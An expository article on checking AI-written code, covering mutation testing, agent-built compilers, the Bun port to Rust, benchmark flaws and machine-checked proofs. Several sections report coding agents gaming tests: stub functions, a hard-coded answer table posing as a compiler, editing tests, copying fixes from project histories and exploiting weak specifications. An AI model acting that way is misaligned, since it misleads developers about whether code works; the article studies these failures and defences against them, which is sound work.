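Suppose the only test of the bill-splitting function checks that the shares sum to the bill. The tool plants a fault that drops the leftover cent, and the test kills that mutant. Then it plants a fault that charges everything to the first person. The test still passes, so the mutant survives and the developer learns that nothing checks whether the split is fair. A third change affects the loop that hands out leftover cents. The loop now runs until its counter equals the number of leftover cents, where before it ran while the counter was smaller.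 The counter starts at zero and rises by one, so both versions stop at the same point. No test could kill this mutant because it behaves exactly like the original. Testers call it equivalent and leave it out of the score:

mutation score = killed / (planted − equivalent)

Suppose a tool plants 100 faults, and 10 of them are equivalent mutants, which don't change the program's behavior. If the tests detect 72 of the other 90, the mutation score is 72 / (100 − 10) = 80%. The 18 undetected faults point to gaps in the tests. The score is only approximate in practice, because no program can identify every equivalent mutant.

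A high score means that the tests detect changes in the code's behaviour, even if that behaviour was wrong to begin with. If the developer mistakenly believed that the first person should pay for everyone, and wrote both the function and its tests on that basis, the tests could still score 100%.

### Meta's generated tests

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used mutation testing to generate tests. Their system, ACH, starts from a description of a concern, such as an earlier privacy fault. A language model plants a similar fault in a piece of code. A second prompt asks the model whether the altered code behaves differently, and a third asks for a test that the original passes and the altered version fails. ACH then runs the test on both versions, so it can guarantee that each test it proposes catches at least one fault that the existing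 tests miss. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that this requirement avoids the usual problem with equivalent mutants, which are altered versions that behave the same as the original. They waste some computing time but never lead to a test.

In late 2024 Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta products including WhatsApp and Instagram. It produced 9,095 mutants, classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour, and generated 571 tests. A system that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded 277 of these, almost half. In trials on WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy.

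ACH uses the current code as its oracle, because every test must pass on that code. If an app already disclosed private information, ACH could generate a test that would fail if someone fixed the disclosure. Engineers reviewing the tests might notice this, but ACH cannot detect it.

The later system that Becker and colleagues describe looks for faults in changes that engineers are about to merge. It uses a change's title, summary and code to infer what the engineer was trying to do, lists ways that could go wrong, and builds mutants of the old code that contain those errors. It then writes tests that the old code passes and the mutants fail, and runs them on the engineer's new version. A failure means the change has altered some behaviour. Becker and colleagues call this a weak catch, because the engineer may have intended the alteration, and a strong catch if it reveals a real fault.

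The method that took the code change into account produced a weak catch for 7.9% of the changes it examined, compared with between 1.6% and 3.6% for generating tests from the old code alone. Across all the methods compared, 22,126 generated tests led to 231 weak catches.

Most weak catches were false alarms, so Becker and colleagues added filters, including a panel of language models that judged whether the new behaviour looked like a mistake and a set of rules for recognising common kinds of false alarm. The panel reduced the number of cases that people had to examine by about 70%. In September and October 2025 the team took the most promising cases to 41 engineers, using a short message to describe the changed behaviour and ask whether it was intended. Eight engineers confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures.

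Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, which is little effort for avoiding four serious failures. But nobody knows how many faults the system missed, and 41 cases are too few for a reliable success rate. The system could detect that behaviour had changed, but even after all the filtering, its verdict on whether the behaviour should have changed was wrong four times out of five, while engineers could usually tell at once.

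### A C compiler checked against another compiler

Agents can get much further without supervision when they have a ready-made oracle. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes having 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. Each agent ran in a loop, choosing a task, doing it and then choosing the next. They worked for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of just under $20,000.

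C suits this approach because compiler developers have spent decades collecting tests for it. The agents could also try to compile existing programs, such as the database SQLite, and check whether they worked. Once the compiler passed 99% of its tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program.

This stopped working with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel is one huge program, so all 16 agents hit the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, a long-established C compiler. A script used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files well enough. If the kernel failed, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed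 down which files caused the failure. Different agents could then work on different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those took a further search.

Carlini says he put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He warned that if the tests were not nearly perfect, "Claude will solve the wrong problem". He looked for good test suites, wrote scripts to build and check open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks that prevented this. He had also decided that the compiler should be independent of other software, compatible with GCC and able to compile Linux.

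The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but it still had substantial faults. It relied on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. It could not compile every project, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

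A compiler can pass 99% of its tests and still not yet be ready to replace GCC. Compilers have to be right on almost every program, and a compiled program can be very slow and still pass a test that checks only whether it gives the right answer.

### Bun's move to a new language

Sumner's project had a stricter aim because people were already using the software. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig code, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many mistakes of that kind. He estimated that three engineers would need a year. With a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and up to 64 agents working at once, the move took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000. The figures are Sumner's own, and Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

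The main oracle was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. The old code was a second oracle. For each file, one agent translated the Zig as literally as possible, and two others checked the translation against the original for mistakes. The Rust compiler then found about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Sumner merged the new version when the whole suite passed on all six platforms. He says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

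Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point he told them to get the code to compile, and they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, a simple case of gaming the tests. Before merging, he checked that the tests were running, tried the program by hand and read much of the new code alongside the old.

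In June Anthropic began shipping the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". In July Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than the latest official release, which supports the claim that Anthropic was already using the Rust version.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the move had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers use assertions to check that something is true while a program runs. In the Zig code, the expression inside an assertion always ran, but the Rust assertion that the agents used is left out of the version that users receive. One such expression also did necessary work, so a feature for web developers worked in test builds but sometimes broke in released ones. In another case, an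 agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the room for long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, less than some real projects needed.

The old program was not always right either. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error message, because the Zig version would run out of memory to track them. The Rust version used less memory, so it read the file and failed the test. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. A test suite with more than a million checks had missed those bugs, and it also missed at least 19 new ones in the Rust version.

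## When code is written to pass its tests

The empty stand-ins that Bun's agents wrote were a small case of gaming the tests. Gaming the tests, also called reward hacking, means writing code that passes the checks without doing the intended task. A coding agent has many chances to do this because it usually sees the test results as it works and keeps revising until everything passes.

### Why a pass can stop being evidence

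Suppose the bill-splitting function has two tests. Splitting 100 cents among three people must give 34, 33 and 33, and splitting 1,000 cents among four must give 250 each. A function that stores those two answers and returns zeros for every other bill passes both. Adding tests doesn't rule this out, because the function can store more answers. Tests determine a program's behaviour only on the inputs they include. If a function returns yes or no for each of 1,000 possible inputs, and the tests check 10 of them, 2<sup>990</sup> different functions pass, but only one is correct for all 1,000.

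Tests are still useful, because a programmer who tries to write the function and makes a mistake will often get many inputs wrong, and a test will probably catch one. Suppose the code is wrong on 5% of inputs. The chance that it passes 60 randomly chosen tests is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, so passing them all is good evidence that the code is wrong on fewer than 5% of inputs. But this assumes that the programmer finished the code before anyone chose the tests. The function with stored answers passes every time, however many other inputs it gets wrong.

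The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat. Imagine that an agent writes 100 versions of a program, each wrong on its own random 5% of inputs, and keeps one that passes all 60 tests. Each version has a 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.046)<sup>100</sup>, about 99%, so the agent will almost certainly end up with a program that has a perfect score but fails on 5% of inputs. A search strong enough to find correct code also finds code that is correct only on the tested inputs, and both get the same score.

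### A compiler that could not compile

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents received a description and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. They could not see a second set, the held-out tests, which combined the same features. On the database task, for example, the visible tests checked separately that the program could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. The benchmark measures gaming as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

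One agent, given the task of writing a C compiler, used an existing compiler to work out the right outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software around the agent favoured the version with the highest score on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

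Outright tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece that could not work with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It's debatable whether this is gaming, since an honest but mediocre programmer could produce the same thing, and Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not cheating deliberately. But a developer who sees only the visible results cannot tell that most queries that combine features fail.

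The largest gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Longer searches did not reliably shrink the gaps. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, on making code faster, measured speed improved without any improvement in realistic performance on 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and on 57.8% after 100.

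Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that Carlini's agents had built. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The main test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs, so the agents had become good at handling those without gaming the tests.

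### Tests that contradict the task

When an agent fails a held-out test, it is hard to tell whether it cheated or made a mistake. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, so that no honest solution could pass. In one version they changed a single expected answer, so that a function meant to return 2 had to return 3. In another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. Any pass therefore meant the model had broken the instructions.

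On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On short, self-contained puzzles with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest.

These are 2025 models, and the newer evidence comes from other kinds of task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gave more recent models 23 computer-security exercises. On average, the models passed 41.5% but solved only 26.1% properly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most, 19, but solved only 8 of them properly. *CheatBench* (2026) planted clues that could lead an agent to a reference answer in tasks such as protein design and working out where a photograph was taken. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, found more of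 the clues than the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on more of those they found. So there's little reason to think the problem disappears as models improve, though neither paper measures how often it occurs in ordinary programming.

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depends on how one scores those attempts:

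| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the task suite can measure reliably. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

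### When the tests themselves are wrong

All of these experiments required a dependable way to recognise correct code, which the best-known coding benchmarks turned out to lack. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems, each taken from a fault that a project had already fixed. A model receives a description of the fault and the old code, and hidden tests check its fix. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it went into the set.

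OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't ask for.

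The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because these were the hard cases. But it amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set, even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

Tests that are too strict can still encourage gaming, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass where an honest solution fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some problems or their fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it cited release notes that named a parameter the tests required but the task description didn't mention.

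OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that are too lenient. On others, a model may have guessed an unstated detail or copied a solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

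The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these runs are comparable, the model could have solved most of the tasks without looking up the fix, and copying raised its score by only about 14 percentage points.

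### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A fix can pass sound tests without gaming them and still not be good enough. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests how much such judgements vary. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automated tests.

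Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't detect. METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate may well be different now.

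Developers already seem to allow for this. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents considered revisions that had passed the automated checks. When a revision restructured existing code, 146 were less willing to accept it without further explanation if AI had written it, and 21 were more willing.

Maintainers' approval doesn't prove that a change works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which a coding agent had claimed to make a program faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown whether the change made the program faster.

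### The case that no fixed checker is enough

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, concludes from problems like these that no fixed checker stays adequate as models improve, so developers must keep improving the checker along with the model. The paper starts from the premise that a checker can only approximate what people want, partly because they often can't say what they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. During training, a model tries many tasks, and whatever earns a high score from the checker is strengthened. If the scores sometimes differ from what people want, a capable enough model will find those cases.

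The paper judges checkers by whether they can be used at scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how hard they are for a model to fool. Tests are easy to scale and fairly hard to fool, but they capture little of the intent. AI judges capture more but are easier to fool. Human experts capture intent well and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

In the team's main experiment, agents tried to fix faults in existing projects. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. With these safeguards in place, agents that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, but agents still retrieved a solution in 4.32% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72.34% passed, compared with 59.99% overall.

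The team therefore added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, file access and network use and lowered the reward for suspicious shortcuts. After each round of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the better-behaved model would have looked worse if judged by the tests alone.

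These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because "clean" means only that the same monitor found nothing, so a trick missing from its list counts as an honest pass. The experiment still gives good reason to update a checker during training, but it covers only one company's models and a few kinds of task.

The conclusion doesn't hold for every program. Suppose the bill-splitting function has to handle only bills up to 100,000 cents and groups of up to ten people. A computer can check all of the roughly one million inputs against the slow but obviously correct version, and a table of stored answers that passed this test would be a correct program. *The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as required, but the theorem doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular program.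 The argument applies where the check leaves out something people care about, as it does for most software.

### Hiding, locking and renewing the tests

Held-out tests are the most direct remedy, since an agent can't hard-code answers to tests it hasn't seen. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero. It also lowered the models' scores on the normal versions of the tasks, probably because the models could no longer learn from failures. A team can avoid this drawback by giving the agent one set of tests and holding back another, much as the software company StrongDM does with its held-out scenarios.

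Held-out tests become less useful as they are reused, though. If developers pass each failure back to the agent, the tests are no longer hidden. Even a score alone reveals information when the agent can submit 100 versions and keep the best. People therefore have to decide how often an agent may see its results, and replace tests that it has effectively learned. They also have to work out what the tests should cover. For example, a held-out set of only valid C programs would have missed the main weakness in Carlini's compiler.

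Write-protecting the tests stops an agent from editing them, but not from writing code that treats the tested cases specially. Zhong and colleagues found write protection particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests. Sometimes a test does need changing, as when Bun's Rust version correctly read a file that the old test required it to reject. Someone other than the coding agent then has to approve the change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots, keeping the checker independent of the model that proposes actions and trying any change to the checker on a separate set of tests first. Locked tests also offer little protection if the agent can weaken the specification they come from.

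Freshly generated tests make stored answers useless. If a property-based testing tool draws 60 new bills after the agent has finished, the earlier calculation holds again, and code that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 4.6% chance of passing. The tool still needs a rule for judging the outputs, and a weak rule can miss errors even on new bills.

Agents can now write such checks. *Veritas* (2026) has a coding agent build a checker for each task. On one benchmark, the checkers' verdicts scored 0.79 for agreement with the official ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best alternative scored 0.73. But official verdicts can be wrong too, as the SWE-bench audits showed.

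Showing the agent more tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler task it grew by 25 points.

### Combining different kinds of check

Each of these remedies catches only some faults. Testing the code on new inputs exposes hard-coded answers, but a fix copied from the internet may be correct and pass any test. A record of the agent's actions can reveal the copying, but a reviewer might still be needed to notice that the code will be hard to maintain. Combining checks helps most when they examine different things, because they are then less likely to miss the same fault.

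One easy addition is to let the agent say that a task is impossible. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Somebody has to answer those requests, but only for the tasks where the agent got stuck. Asking a model to review its own progress for signs of gaming worked less well. In the speed experiments, it reduced gaming on one benchmark under some settings and increased it on another.

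People still do much of the upkeep. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes agents that repeatedly improved programs for solving logic problems, but people had built the checker by hand, and the paper called their expertise indispensable. Since then, agents have taken over part of this work. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter narrowed 731 tasks to 286 suspicious ones. AI investigators supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete code pass. According to OpenAI, the engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

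## Proofs written by AI and checked by machine

A function that splits a bill can pass any fixed set of tests by storing the expected answers and returning zeros for every other bill. But nobody can prove that its shares always sum to the bill, because that is false for the bills it hasn't stored. A proof rules out this kind of gaming for any precisely stated property. Proofs used to take so much expert labour that few projects used them, but AI models can now write many of them.

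### How a proof covers every input

An honest bill-splitting function divides the bill, *b* cents, by the number of people, *n*. Each person owes *q* cents and *r* cents are left over, so *b* = *nq* + *r*. The function charges *r* of the people one cent extra. They pay *q* + 1 cents each and the other *n* − *r* people pay *q*, which comes to

*r*(*q* + 1) + (*n* − *r*)*q* = *nq* + *r* = *b*

The letters can stand for any bill and any group of at least one person, so this line covers every case, whereas testing a million random bills checks only those million cases.

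Proving that code with a loop is correct also requires an invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. The slow version of the function hands out one cent at a time until none remain. Its invariant is that the cents handed out plus the cents remaining equal the bill. This is true at the start, and each pass only moves one cent from the second amount to the first, so it is still true at the end. Since no cents remain by then, the whole bill has been divided. In a large program, finding the right invariants is often the hardest part of the proof.

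### How an agent builds a proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), people write programs, statements about those programs, and proofs of the statements. The assistant displays a statement as a goal, with the facts available for proving it. A person or an AI agent then proposes a step. If the step is valid, the assistant displays what is left to prove; otherwise it returns an error.

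Suppose an agent has to prove that *r*(*q* + 1) + (*n* − *r*)*q* = *b*, and is given that *b* = *nq* + *r*. It replaces *b* with *nq* + *r*, and Lean displays the new goal. The agent then tries a built-in procedure for arithmetic, which fails. When Lean subtracts whole numbers, it counts 3 − 5 as 0, so the equation would be false if *r* were larger than *n*. The agent can work this out from the remaining goal. It searches Lean's library, finds a theorem that a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, and tries again. This time no goals remain. The theorem requires *n* to be at least 1, so the agent also has to use the assumption that there is at least one person to pay.

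The proof assistant passes the finished proof to its proof checker, a small program that accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces the idea to Automath, which the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn developed in 1967. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a checker can be written in a few thousand lines of code. The AI model, the search procedures and the library tools don't need to be reliable, because the checker examines whatever they produce.

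How much information an agent receives after a failed step matters in practice. Rocq's ordinary error messages identify the line that failed but leave out the goal at that point. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reruns the check to recover the goal and the available facts. It also temporarily skips a failed part of the proof so that the model receives errors from later parts at the same time. The model can then look up theorems elsewhere in the project and rewrite any or all of the proof.

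On a sample of theorems from existing Rocq projects, the agent proved 90.3%. General-purpose coding agents did about as well but cost more. An earlier system for seL4, an operating-system kernel, chose one proof step at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that it proved 77% of theorems on average, but only about 20% of those whose known proofs were longer than ten lines. In both cases, people had already written the programs and chosen the theorems, so the results leave out much of the work of verifying a new program.

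### Why nobody has to read the proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis worried about a programmer who receives 20,000 lines of proof and can only take them on faith. Adam Langley, a programmer, answers this worry in *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Once the statement is right, he writes, it only matters that a proof exists. An agent may propose a hundred wrong steps before it finds one that works, but the wrong ones do no harm because the checker rejects them. But if a model writes the wrong expected answer into a unit test, somebody has to notice.

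Langley mentions two exceptions. Developers may have to repair proofs whenever the code changes, which is easier if the proofs are well organised. Complicated proofs can also make the checker use enormous amounts of memory. AI may help with the first, since an agent can write a new proof where a person would have had to repair the old one.

People still have to read the statement being proved. De Moura writes that "A proof cannot be gamed", but this is true only if the statement rules out everything unwanted. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models by rewarding them for writing programs that passed a verifier. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications.

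### An array access in a decompressor

Langley tried this by writing a decompressor for Zstandard, a popular compression format, in Lean. A compressed file consists of blocks, each with a short header that gives its type and size. One type of block holds a single byte for the decompressor to repeat many times. When Langley's program reaches such a block, it reads the contents and takes the first byte.

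If the contents were empty, there would be no first byte to take. A program in C might then read whatever happened to be next in memory, which is a common source of security holes. Many newer languages would stop the program with an error. Lean allows a third option, which is to prove before the program ever runs that the contents can't be empty. The proof goes like this:

1. The function that reads the contents either fails or returns exactly as many bytes as the program asked for.
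2. The program asked for the block's content size.
3. For this type of block, the content size is always one. Langley proved this as a separate small theorem, which follows directly from how the program calculates the size.
4. The program reaches this line only for this type of block, so the contents are one byte long and have a first byte.

In Lean, this takes one line next to the array access, plus the small theorem. It holds for every file, including one an attacker designed to make the program fail.

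Langley also wanted a much harder proof, about the table the program uses to decode symbols. He used the three sample tables in the format's public description as unit tests, but the theorem covers every table the function can produce. Among other things, it guarantees that each table has the right size, that decoding never leads to an entry outside the table, and that for each symbol exactly one entry leads to any given next entry. Several AI models proved the theorem automatically in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota on a $20-a-month subscription.

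The theorem assumes that the function returns a table, so it would be vacuously true, and useless, if the function never returned one. The three unit tests rule that out, so even here the proof benefits from a few ordinary tests.

This was one small program, and Langley says he wrote it to learn Lean. The models had to change his table-building code to make the proof easier, and the finished decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one.

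### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus, two other widely used tools, need fewer explicit proof steps. The developer writes the required properties and the invariants into the program itself. The tool turns these into logical formulas, which an automated solver tries to prove. For the slow bill-splitting loop, the developer would write that the shares must add up to the bill and that the two piles of cents always add up to it, and the solver would probably complete the proof.

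Langley writes that the solver can run for hours without any sign of whether it will succeed, and that experienced users develop a "sixth sense" for what suits it. De Moura argues that a simple pass or fail gives an AI model nothing to learn from, and that proofs relying on the solver often break when it changes. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, but *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) offers some support for it.

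Fang and Xiong asked an agent to write a program that imitates a simple processor with 47 instructions, and to prove it correct, within 30 minutes. With Rocq, the agent finished without human help. It proved, for example, that the number of storage slots in the processor stays at 32 whichever instruction runs. The agent then used a tool to turn the Rocq code into 2,848 lines of C++, which passed 265 generated tests and ran on 98.2 million fuzzed inputs without a crash. With Dafny, the agent did not finish the verification in the same time. Fang and Xiong attribute this to Rocq's explicit goals, which gave the agent more useful information than the timeouts from Dafny's solver, but they compared the tools on only one task.

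Solvers did much better in Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. ("Vericoding" means having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification.) Nine models had five attempts at most tasks, and the usual headline figures count a task as solved if any of the nine succeeded:

| Tool | How it proves | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
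|---|---|---|---|
| **Dafny** | Automated solver | 67.5% | 82% |
| **Verus** | Automated solver | 30.9% | 44% |
| **Lean** | Proof assistant | 17.9% | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues give two likely reasons for the low score. The models' training data probably contained more mathematics than software in Lean, and on most tasks the setup showed the models Lean's remaining goals no more than five times, whereas a person would see them after every step. Agents like the one Zhou and colleagues built receive the goals throughout, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of what proof assistants can do with a good setup.

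Most of these tasks involved a single function, and a typical solution had fewer than 100 lines. In a small manual check of the successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones, so those proofs were valid but did not prove what people had intended.

### From functions to whole programs

By 2026, agents were completing larger projects. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, including the correctness of five optimisations. De Moura wrote none of the roughly 7,400 lines, though he did tell one stuck agent to read the documentation. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler for which Claude Code wrote all the code and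 proofs. The proofs guarantee that the compiler generates correct code.

Developers chose these projects themselves and reported them as successes, so a benchmark gives a better idea of how often agents fail. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) adapted 43 existing software projects to Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had 90 minutes to write a project's code and prove that it met every specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a very high effort setting, completed 27 projects and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Ten projects were not completed by any model, even when the models were given the code and only had to write the proofs.

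GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. It did not come close to proving most of the rest, which often depended on the same few invariants that it never found. In the projects that agents completed, helper theorems made up about three quarters of a typical proof, and nearly all the agents reused some of them for several specifications. Specifications that needed no helper theorems were much easier to prove. In runs where agents also wrote the code, they proved 83.9% of these, compared with 50.6% of those that depended on a chain of four or more helper theorems.

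Agents also tended to settle on their code early and spend the rest of the time on proofs, even when different code would have been easier to prove. In five cases, however, Ye and colleagues found that an agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one. It then proved all 250 specifications, up from 201 with the original code.

This score is strict, because a project with 60 of its 61 specifications proved counts as a failure. Ye and colleagues reason that there may be a real fault where the proof is missing. That's fair if the goal is to call the whole program verified, but a team could keep the 60 proofs, test the last property, and still be better off than with tests alone. The time limit also held some agents back, as Claude Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when time ran out.

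Most working software is written in languages such as Python and has no formal specifications. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides them for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repaired Python faults. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's fixes that passed every hidden test violated these specifications on some input. When the model received a correct specification to prove its fix against, the share of problems it solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Some of that gain may come from extra information in the specifications, because Ma and colleagues used the hidden tests to judge whether each one was strict enough.

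### What a proof costs

The seL4 project shows how much labor this work used to take. According to Langley's summary of the team's account, its engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program, and produced more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

With AI, a person no longer has to write the proofs, but they are still much longer than the code. A third of the way through Ye and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5's code had settled at a median of 65 lines, while its proofs grew to a median of 1,077 lines, or around 17 for each line of code. The programs are much smaller than seL4 and the languages are different, but proof still makes up most of the text.

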